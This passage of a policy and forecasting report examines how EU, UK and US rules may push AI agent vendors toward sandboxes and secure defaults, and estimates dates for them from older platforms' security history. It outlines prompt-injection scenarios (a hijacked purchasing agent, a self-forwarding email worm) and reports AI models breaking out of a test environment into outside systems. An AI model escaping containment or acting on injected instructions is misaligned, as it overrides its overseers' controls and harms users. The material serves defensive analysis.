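The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) applies much more broadly, setting security requirements for most software and hardware sold in the EU. The law firm CMS explains in *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product?* that the CRA covers a product together with its "remote data processing", meaning servers that the product needs to work and that its maker is responsible for.

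The CRA therefore probably covers an agent that people install, such as Claude Code or Codex, along with the vendor's servers that run the model. Coverage is less certain for an agent that people use only through a website. The European Commission's July 2026 guidance addresses which cloud services count, according to the law firm Noerr's *EU-Kommission konkretisiert den Cyber Resilience Act*. OpenClaw may avoid most of the requirements, because the CRA exempts free, open-source software unless someone supplies it as part of a business. A company that sold a product built on OpenClaw would be responsible for the whole product.

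Several of the CRA's requirements resemble changes that PC makers adopted only after years of attacks:

- The product must come with secure default settings.
- Where automatic security updates are suitable, they must be on unless the user opts out.
- The design must limit both the ways in for an attacker and the damage from a successful attack.
- The product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale.
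- The maker must fix flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years.

Makers apply these requirements based on their own assessment of the product's risks. A maker that builds a sandbox but ships it switched off would have to explain why its default is still secure. Anthropic could answer that a second model reviews Claude Code's actions, and a regulator might accept that. Users could presumably still turn a sandbox off, so the CRA could make sandboxing the default but probably not mandatory.

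The requirement about known vulnerabilities is harder to apply to agents, because every vendor knows that its agent is vulnerable to prompt injection. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that nobody may ever fully prevent it, according to ADS Group's *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches*. Taken literally, the requirement might keep every current agent off the EU market. Regulators will more likely ask what the vendor has done to limit the damage, which favors sandboxes and designs like CaMeL over training alone.

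Since September 11, 2026, the CRA has required makers to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms. The first report is due within 24 hours. If this duty had covered Cline in February, the company would have had a day to report the malicious release. It could still have ignored Adnan Khan's private warning, because the duty to fix flaws without delay starts only later, with the main requirements.

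Those apply from December 11, 2027, which is still the date on the official timeline in the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. Products already on sale by then are generally exempt unless their makers substantially modify them, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. That exemption would have covered Windows XP for years. It should matter less for agents because their makers keep adding new abilities.

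The Product Compliance Institute's *Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that national market surveillance authorities will enforce the CRA. They can fine a company up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. TechTarget's *EU Cyber Resilience Act reporting* also lists recalls and market bans as possible consequences. Most makers will check their own products for compliance. Browsers are in a category with stricter checks, so the browser Comet may face more scrutiny than a coding agent that can do more harm.

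Vendors could limit the changes to Europe, as Apple did when the Digital Markets Act forced it to allow other app stores. But Apple was protecting its commission, and an agent vendor would gain much less from maintaining a second, less safe set of defaults outside Europe.

### When an agent deletes the family photos

The revised EU Product Liability Directive makes companies pay for certain kinds of damage. The old version dated from 1985, and lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software. The new one counts software and AI as products, and a victim doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. The law firm Reed Smith explains that a missing security update can count as a defect and that companies can't use contracts to escape liability. The license that protected Timberline would not block such a claim.

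Suppose a web page hijacks an agent on a home PC and the agent deletes a family's only copies of its photos. The family could sue the vendor under the directive, which covers the destruction of personal data. The family would have to show that the agent was defective, but a court could presume the defect if the technical details made this too difficult. The vendor couldn't reduce its liability by blaming the attacker. It could argue that nobody could have discovered such a defect at the time, but this defence would be weak because prompt injection is so well known.

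The directive wouldn't help many other victims. Only individuals can claim compensation, so PocketOS would get none for its deleted databases, and the accountant's firm would get none for the stolen tax numbers. The directive also excludes breaches of privacy that cause no other damage and purely financial losses, such as the cost of flights booked for the wrong weekend.

In the worked example, victims lose $200 million and the vendor gains $65 million by shipping first. Suppose a quarter of those losses occur in the EU and the directive covers half of them. The vendor would then pay $25 million and still gain $40 million by shipping first. The directive might change the decision to ship first for an agent that often destroys personal files, but probably not for one that mostly leaks business email.

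EU countries have until December 9, 2026, to put the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* says it applies to products placed on the market after December 8. By June only about a third of the countries had published draft laws, according to the law firm Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Missing the deadline will delay claims in a country, though countries have little room to weaken the rules. Lawsuits take years, so the first judgments about agents may come well after the CRA applies in full.

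### Advice from NIST and the NCSC

The US has no equivalent of the CRA. Its standards institute, NIST, has started several projects on agent security, but all of them are voluntary for companies. MeriTalk reported that in January 2026 NIST's AI center, CAISI, asked companies how they measure and improve the security of agents, and warned that agents could be open to hijacking. The next month, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) promised voluntary guidelines, support for shared protocols, and research on how agents prove their identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project on agent identity, and NIST was still publishing blog posts about it in late October.

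CAISI is now called CAISSI because a September executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials there. The move could slow the center's work or give it more influence.

NIST's project to write security controls for AI agents is the most likely to become binding, but it has produced the least so far. The controls would build on SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security controls that federal agencies have to use. In August 2025 NIST proposed one version for agents that work alone and another for groups of agents. Fourteen months later, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* listed a draft outline only for predictive AI, meaning systems that make forecasts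 or sort things into categories. If the agent versions appear and the White House makes agencies follow them, they could work like the 2007 rule for Windows.

On November 9 NIST also published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a draft catalog of attacks that focuses on those against agents. The draft is open for comments until December 18. NIST intends it to supply a common vocabulary for later standards, so it won't change any product's settings by itself.

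NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for when an agent gets out of control, such as monitoring it and notifying the government. These would have been useful to the laboratories whose agents escaped their tests. But they don't cover prompt injection, because the document defines a control incident as one in which neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to act.

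The NCSC gave blunter advice in May 2026, when it joined agencies from Australia, the US, Canada and New Zealand in issuing the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It advised organizations to use agents only for low-risk tasks and never to give them broad access. In one of the guide's scenarios, an agent that approves purchases has wide access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent did everything. The agencies recommend strict least privilege and warn against checking permissions only when the agent starts up.

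Many people already use agents in ways this advice rules out, since Dots can send email and buy things. The NCSC can't fine anyone for that, but British advice has become law before. In 2018 the government published a voluntary code for smart devices, such as cameras and doorbells, that discouraged shipping every device with the same password. A European standard followed in 2020, and Britain banned the practice in April 2024.

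AI security has reached the second of those steps. The government published a voluntary code in January 2025, which became the basis for a European standard, ETSI EN 304 223. The NCSC's guidance on agents refers to that standard and recommends secure default settings, according to CyberMaterial's *NCSC releases agentic AI security*. The smart-device rules took five and a half years to go from code to law, and Britain hasn't committed to a law on agent security.

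### Laws written for catastrophes

The best-known American AI laws mostly don't address the security of AI agents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the WannaCry worm cost about $1 billion in total. An agent that emails one firm's tax numbers to a thief would do far too little damage to meet the law's threshold.

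New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, as The Paypers explained in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). A developer could choose to cover prompt injection in its published safety framework, and an Illinois auditor might then check whether the developer had followed it. None of the three laws requires developers to use a sandbox.

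The EU AI Act has more to do with everyday security, but only for certain uses. Companies that sell "high-risk" AI systems, including those that rank job applicants, will have to make them resist manipulation. That should cover a CV with a hidden instruction to rate its author the best fit. An ordinary coding or email assistant isn't high-risk. This year the EU postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, for hiring and similar uses, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

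The table gives the strongest effect that each instrument could plausibly have on agents used at home or in an office.

| Instrument | Possible effect | Earliest date | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Sandboxes and automatic updates on by default | December 2027 | National authorities |
| Product Liability Directive | Safer defaults, to avoid claims | December 2026 | Victims, in court |
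| EU AI Act | Resistance to manipulation required in high-risk uses | December 2027 | National authorities |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | No direct effect on defaults | 2026 to 2028 | Mainly state attorneys general |
| NIST's controls for agents | Protections required in federal agencies | No date | The White House and the agencies |
| NCSC guidance | Careful organizations switch on what is available | Now | Nobody |
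| FTC action | One company has to fix its product | Any time | The FTC |

The FTC could act soonest, because it needs no new law. A case against a vendor that advertised an agent as safe while knowing it wasn't would resemble the Passport case, and one over a careless design that let strangers use an agent's access would resemble the HTC case. But the FTC brings such cases against one company at a time, usually after the harm has occurred.

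### Do fixed rules go stale?

Critics of security laws point out that software changes faster than legislation. In 1995, for example, the US government certified Windows NT 3.5 against criteria from the 1980s, and the certificate covered only a computer with no network connection. The web was already spreading, and within a few years the worst attacks on Windows came over the network. Similarly, a rule written in early 2025 might have required coding agents to ask permission before every command, shortly before evidence showed that this helps little.

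The CRA's drafters tried to avoid this by setting broad goals in the law and leaving the details to technical standards. This mostly shifts the problem to the standards. More of them are due on October 30, 2027, six weeks before makers have to comply, and agents may work quite differently by then. NIST has responded by issuing new editions of its attack catalog, but a vocabulary is easier to revise than a legal duty.

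Some rules could stay relevant longer because they don't depend on a particular technology. The Frontier Model Forum describes what practitioners call the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. One proposal is to never give an agent all three at once. A regulator could make that the default without specifying a sandbox or a model. This restriction would have kept the accountant's agent from leaking the tax numbers, but the Forum acknowledges that such limits can make agents less useful.

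The other common objection is that rules favor large companies. Suppose compliance costs $500,000 a year. A vendor with 10 million customers pays 5 cents for each, while a startup with 10,000 customers pays $50. Something similar seems to have happened with the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that after it took effect in 2018, websites used fewer outside technology suppliers, and the market for those suppliers became more concentrated, with Google gaining share.

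Lawmakers have mostly responded by exempting or helping small firms. The main duties under the New York law apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The CRA covers small firms too, but the Commission wrote its guidance with particular attention to them, according to CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance to support implementation of the Cyber Resilience Act*. A minimum standard can also help a small vendor that takes security seriously, because rivals could no longer undercut it by skipping security work.

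However, exemptions leave some people unprotected. Volunteers and small projects often maintain the agents that most need safer defaults, such as OpenClaw. Volunteers might well stop publishing if they had to meet the CRA's full requirements. If they are exempt, the law will most help customers of the large vendors, who are already better protected.

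## Turning the historical record into dates

The Cyber Resilience Act's main requirements start on December 11, 2027, one of the few fixed dates in agent security. Most other dates have to be estimated from how long each protection took on older platforms and how much faster agents seem to be developing. These estimates can differ by decades depending on which old delay you compare with which new one.

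### How long each platform took

Each of the last three columns of the table gives the years when the protection became available, became the default and became required. A dash means that step hasn't happened.

| Platform | Opened | First mass attack | Isolation | Signing | Store control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCs, later Windows | Late 1970s | About 1990 | 2012 / – / – | 1996 / – / – | 2012 / – / – |
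| Mac OS X | 2001 | 2012 | 2011 / – / – | 2007 / 2012 / – | 2011 / – / – |
| Web pages in browsers | 1993 | 2004 | 2008 / 2008 / 2008 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| iPhone apps | 2008 | 2015 | 2008 / 2008 / 2008 | 2008 / 2008 / 2008 | 2008 / 2008 / 2008 |
| Android apps | 2008 | 2011 | 2008 / 2008 / 2008 | 2008 / 2008 / 2008 | 2008 / 2008 / – |
| Chrome extensions | 2010 | About 2012 | 2010 / 2010 / 2010 | 2010 / 2010 / 2010 | 2010 / 2012 / 2014 |
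| npm packages | 2010 | 2021 | – / – / – | 2023 / – / – | – / – / – |

Some of these dates are judgment calls. A mass attack here means one that reached many ordinary users, and someone else might pick a year or two earlier or later. The browser row uses Chrome's dates and leaves out old plug-ins such as Flash, which ran outside the sandbox. Android's signatures didn't identify the developer until this year.

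A *lag* is the time from a starting event to a stage, so its length depends on the starting event. Windows made app isolation available in 2012, 19 years after Windows NT, about 22 years after viruses became common and about 35 years after the first PCs. All three figures are correct, but a comparison between PCs and agents has to measure both lags from the same kind of event.

### A speed-up factor for attacks

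The speed-up factor, *s*, is the historical lag divided by the agent lag, for a stage that both have already passed. If PCs took 10 years to reach some stage and agents took one year, *s* is 10. A later stage that took PCs 20 years should then take agents two. In general:

**future date = starting event + (historical lag ÷ *s*)**

In Second Thoughts, Newman puts the gap between the first PCs and serious viruses at 10 to 15 years. Attackers flooded ClawHub with malicious skills about three months after OpenClaw's release. Dividing 120 to 180 months by 3 months puts *s* somewhere between 40 and 60.

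However, Newman counts from the first PCs of any kind, while the three-month figure starts from a single product. A fairer starting point for agents would be AutoGPT, an open-source agent from the spring of 2023. The ClawHub attack came nearly three years later, so *s* drops to between about 3½ and 5.

Attackers in 2026 also had password stealers ready to deliver and buyers for what they stole, which early virus writers lacked. Halstead and Righetti describe how quickly attacks can follow once the tools exist. In April 2017 a group leaked hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had developed, and within two months attackers had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya. A short lag before attacks may therefore show only that criminals were ready.

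### Why protections need their own factor

Suppose *s* were also 50 for protections. Windows took about 14 years, from NT to Vista, to start programs with ordinary rights by default. Dividing by 50 gives just over three months, so OpenClaw would have had a similar default by early March 2026. In December, its sandbox is still off by default. Office took 27 years to block internet macros by default, which would shrink to six and a half months. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated prompt injection through web pages in early 2023, but nobody had a comparable default by that fall.

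An attacker can publish a malicious skill without anyone's permission and loses little if it fails. A vendor has to build the protection, keep existing tools working and persuade customers to accept whatever breaks. Li and colleagues add that operating systems gained their protections because designers assumed a running program might be hostile, whereas agent makers treated the model as cooperative. As a result, agents gained the functions of an operating system in about three years, but the protections came late and were incomplete.

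A better factor comes from protections that agents already have. The table compares how long each took to become available.

| Protection | Historical lag | Agent lag | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox, compared with Windows | 19 years from NT | 8 months (Claude Code) | 29 |
| Sandbox, compared with the Mac | 10 years from Mac OS X | 8 months (Claude Code) | 15 |
| Malware scanning in a store | 40 months (Android) | 3 months (ClawHub) | 13 |
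| Review before publication | 6½ years (Android) | 7 months (ClawHub) | 11 |
| General defense against data that acts as instructions | 16 years, from the Morris worm to XP's Service Pack 2 | 39 months, from Greshake and colleagues to FIDES | 5 |

The middle value is 13, but the first two rows reuse the same eight months, and the table includes only protections that have arrived. Other reference classes give very different answers. Phones isolated apps from the start, so their lag is zero. Agents are slower than phones by any measure. npm still has no isolation of its own after 16 years, which would put *s* at 24 or more.

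This first stage is nearly complete for isolation. All five agents that Li and colleagues checked for operating-system features, including AutoGPT, now offer a sandbox on the host computer. The longer delay is between offering a protection and turning it on for everyone.

### From available to default

Claude Code got its optional sandbox in October 2025. The next table applies five older delays to that date, using three values of *s*. "Passed" means the formula's date has gone by without the sandbox becoming the default. The last column gives the highest *s* that still fits, given that about 14 months have passed.

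| Older protection | From available to default | *s* = 1 | *s* = 2 | *s* = 4 | Highest *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome's store as the normal source of extensions | 2 years | Oct. 2027 | Passed | Passed | 1.7 |
| Windows XP's firewall | 34 months | Aug. 2028 | Mar. 2027 | Passed | 2.4 |
| Signed programs on the Mac | 5 years | Oct. 2030 | Apr. 2028 | Jan. 2027 | 4.3 |
| Blocking of Office macros | 6 years | Oct. 2031 | Oct. 2028 | Apr. 2027 | 5.1 |
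| NT's file permissions on home PCs | 8 years | Oct. 2033 | Oct. 2029 | Oct. 2027 | 6.9 |

At the factor of 13 from the previous table, even the eight-year delay shrinks to about seven months, and Claude Code's sandbox would have become the default by summer. Agents are therefore reaching the default stage much more slowly than they reached the available stage. This makes sense because Anthropic could build its sandbox from parts that macOS and Linux already had, but turning it on for everyone depends on how much breakage customers will tolerate. There's little reason to think that tolerance has grown by a factor of 13.

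XP's firewall is the closest match, since it was also finished but switched off. Its timeline suggests a date between early 2027 and the summer of 2028. Chrome moved faster under pressure from the Spectre flaw, and began separating websites by default about seven months after first offering the option. Windows, by contrast, has offered app isolation for 14 years without making it the default for desktop programs.

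Codex already has a sandbox by default, so a vendor can skip this delay. Claude Code instead has a second model that reviews actions by default, which could make a sandbox seem less urgent even though the two protect against different failures.

Models also improve without anyone changing a setting. GPT-Red helped OpenAI cut failures on one benchmark sixfold in four months, and three more sixfold cuts at that pace would make failures 216 times rarer within a year. But attackers improve too, so we can't use a falling failure rate on a fixed benchmark to predict when agents will become safe.

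### How published forecasts turned out

Metaculus is a website that combines many people's predictions. In July 2025, its question *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) had a median forecast of July 10, 2028, with half the probability between January 2027 and May 2030. A year later, OpenAI said that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems (Kahn and Forlini, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, 2026).

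The question was still open at the time of that median forecast. The breakout appears to meet the question's conditions, though formal resolution depends on Metaculus' detailed criteria. If the breakout counts, it came about two years before the median date. That median was never a firm estimate, because only 14 people had made predictions and it had been June 2029 a month or so earlier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues that several independent benchmarks had already pointed to this ability, although the details would have been hard to predict.

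Forecasters made the opposite mistake about harm, expecting it too early. In May 2023, 43 of them answered Metaculus' *When will an agentized-LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported* (2023), which asked when such an agent would first do significant real-world harm. Their median answer was May 2024, but the question was still unresolved in June 2025.

Low probabilities for specific disasters have done well so far:

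- Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) ended at 0.4 percent for an attack before 2025, and none happened.
- Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) gave 5 percent, with only three weeks of the year left, and also resolved "No".
- The RAND Forecasting Initiative ended at 4 percent for a disruptive AI-enabled attack by a state before July 2026, which didn't happen.

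These results support caution less strongly than they appear to. Someone who predicts "not this year" every year will be right until the year the event happens, and the breakout at OpenAI came less than two years after the 5 percent forecast.

Specialists were reasonably good at predicting the kind of attack. In *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll*, Jagielski (2025) asked security researchers at a machine-learning conference for the worst result of prompt injection they expected that year. Twelve named malicious code and eleven named stolen data. One guessed that total damage would stay below $10 million. Newman wrote that summer that no real attacks were known. The most popular prediction, malicious code, came true a few weeks late, in February 2026, when the Cline attack put unwanted software on developers' machines.

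Two people have predicted an agent worm. One of them, Lemmer-Webber, wrote in March 2026 that the first was "months away, if that". Lemmer-Webber expected it to start in a project that used agents to review or write code, appear among open-source developers, spread with stolen login details, and vary its technique from one attack to the next. Nine months later, no such worm is publicly known.

The prediction was partly right about how malware would spread. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) describes several worms that spread through package registries in 2026. Each stole a developer's publishing keys and used them to infect every package those keys could reach. That matches two of the four features, but Trent doesn't describe agents as driving the attacks. A worm that contained a language model and could vary its technique existed in June, but only in a laboratory.

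Miessler (2026), in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, expected the conditions for a different kind of worm by late 2026 or early 2027. In this scenario, attackers collect email addresses and web forms but wait until most people have an agent reading their mail. They then send an injection that steals data and forwards itself to each victim's contacts. GPT-Red had already found a self-copying injection in simulation, which OpenAI disclosed five weeks after Miessler's post, as Cross reported. Miessler gave no probability or final date, so nobody can yet score the prediction. A version of the worm that only collected passwords might go unnoticed for months.

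Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts of AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and found most of them too slow. Todd had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. In a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

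Halstead and Righetti found the same bias in their own survey. They asked experts and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, when AI would let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers build the kind of exploit behind WannaCry within three months. The median answer was 2031 among experts and 2029 among superforecasters. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look conservative.

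But Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and jobs by now. Forecasters underestimated what models could do but were more accurate about how slowly the rest of the economy would change. A new default setting requires both technical work and changes in how customers work, so it will probably arrive more slowly than model improvements but faster than broader economic change. This gives us reason to expect attackers to improve quickly, but not to assume that safe defaults will arrive as fast.

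### The probabilities

The probabilities below are judgments made for this report, based on the available-to-default table with *s* between 1 and 4 and adjusted for each product's incentives and the laws that apply to it. Each test is something an outsider could check.

| Kind of agent | Test | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed coding agents | On a new business installation of both Claude Code and Codex, the operating system blocks a shell command that tries to write outside the project folder | 45% | 70% | 88% |
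| Large vendors' consumer agents | Dots and at least one rival from Anthropic, Google or Meta have a published rule, enforced outside the model and on by default, that stops private data from going to a new recipient after the agent reads a stranger's text | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| Self-hosted agents | A new installation of OpenClaw, or of whichever self-hosted agent has replaced it as the most popular, runs shell commands in a sandbox that can't read the user's other files | 30% | 50% | 70% |

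*Managed coding agents* get the highest numbers because Codex already passes its half of the test. Anthropic has a commercial reason to turn on Claude Code's sandbox, since it removes most permission prompts. The Cyber Resilience Act also requires secure defaults from late 2027. The main reason for doubt is that Anthropic may consider its reviewing model sufficient, which wouldn't pass the test because the operating system has to do the blocking.

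*Consumer agents* need a different test. For Dots, which run in the cloud, the remaining risk is misuse of the email and other accounts that users connect. FIDES, which can enforce rules against such misuse, became available to developers in May 2026. Office macros are the closest precedent, because blocking them also disabled a feature customers used. Dividing the six-year delay for macros by *s* and counting from May 2026 gives May 2029 at *s* = 2 and May 2032 at *s* = 1. An agent could pass the test even if its user can approve exceptions, which makes such a rule easier for customers to accept.

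*Self-hosted agents* are harder to predict because volunteers maintain many of them, the Cyber Resilience Act mostly exempts free projects, and OpenClaw attracts people who want an agent that can do anything. But OpenClaw's makers could turn the sandbox on in a single release, and Microsoft has already helped build a version that uses Windows containers.

Passing one of these tests wouldn't make an agent secure. A harder test would let an attacker use the strongest model the public can buy and try 300 times in each of 100 realistic scenarios. To pass, the agent would have to resist every attack in at least 99 scenarios and still complete 90 percent of the ordinary tasks it could do without protection. With Google's surrounding defenses turned off, Gemini 4 Argon failed in 34 of 100 scenarios after 320 tries. This reference puts the chance that a large vendor's consumer agent passes at 10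 percent by the end of 2028 and 30 percent by the end of 2030.

### What would move these dates

A major worm would matter most for self-hosted agents. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that by mid-2028 a worm harms at least 100,000 people by running commands through their agents. XP's firewall became the default a year after Blaster, and an agent's maker could move faster, so the chance of a default sandbox by the end of 2028 would then be about 80 percent. Without such a worm it would be about 40 percent. Together these give the 50 percent in the table:

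**(0.25 × 0.80) + (0.75 × 0.40) = 0.50**

If a worm is twice as likely, the same calculation gives 60 percent, so even a large disagreement about worms changes this forecast only moderately.

A worm that spread through ordinary email permissions would do less to make vendors adopt safe defaults, and might raise the consumer figure for 2028 from 30 to 40 percent. Vendors would certainly respond, but Microsoft responded to Melissa, which also spread by email, mostly by adding warnings.

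A liability ruling is unlikely to arrive in time to affect the 2027 figures. If a European court made a vendor pay by early 2028 for family photos that its hijacked agent had deleted, other vendors would have a strong reason to keep agents away from personal files. The coding figure for the end of that year might then rise from 70 to 80 percent. The ruling would help less with leaked email, which the EU's product liability rules mostly don't cover. Those rules also exempt free open-source software supplied outside a business, so OpenClaw's volunteers would feel little direct pressure.

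A new platform could have the largest effect and is the hardest to predict. Judging by phones, an agent built into a new operating system could have strict limits from the first day. If such an agent replaced OpenClaw as the most popular self-hosted agent, the self-hosted test could be met almost at once.

But being new doesn't make a platform secure. OpenClaw was new in November 2025, and it shipped with its sandbox off because it ran on PCs where programs already had their user's full authority. A new platform would have the same problem if its developers promised compatibility with everybody's existing skills and MCP servers. The process of securing agents could also start over if they moved to a new device with few protections.

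### Are five cases enough?

One objection is that five kinds of platform are too few to support a forecast, especially when the same companies appear in several of them. Google, for example, made Chrome, Android and the extension store.

Statisticians have a formula for how much overlap weakens a sample. If *n* cases have an average correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent cases. If we guess that the correlation is 0.5, five cases carry about as much information as 5 ÷ 3, or roughly 1.7, independent cases.

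The geometric mean, which suits quantities compared by ratio, of the five delays in the available-to-default table is 51 months. If the delays were independent, a rough 95 percent range for the true average would run from 31 to 84 months. Because they are correlated, it runs from 21 months to about 10 years. Adding Chrome's separation of websites, which took seven months to become the default, lowers the average to about three years. Counting protections that never became the default would raise it. This evidence can't support a reliable forecast of a single year.

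The objection is right about precision, and the forecasts allow for it by spreading their probability over many years. But the record is still useful, because the table of platforms shows a difference that doesn't depend on an accurate average. New platforms usually isolated programs from the start, while Windows and the Mac never made isolation the default for existing programs. This difference is the main reason the self-hosted figures are lower than the coding ones.

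The alternatives have no better data. Extrapolating from agents alone, for example, means relying on about three years of history, most of it from a few companies. That history is growing, though, and should gradually replace the PC record. If Claude Code's sandbox is still optional at the end of 2027, the upper limit on *s* from the comparison with XP's firewall will fall from 2.4 to 1.3. The later dates in the table would then need to be pushed back too.
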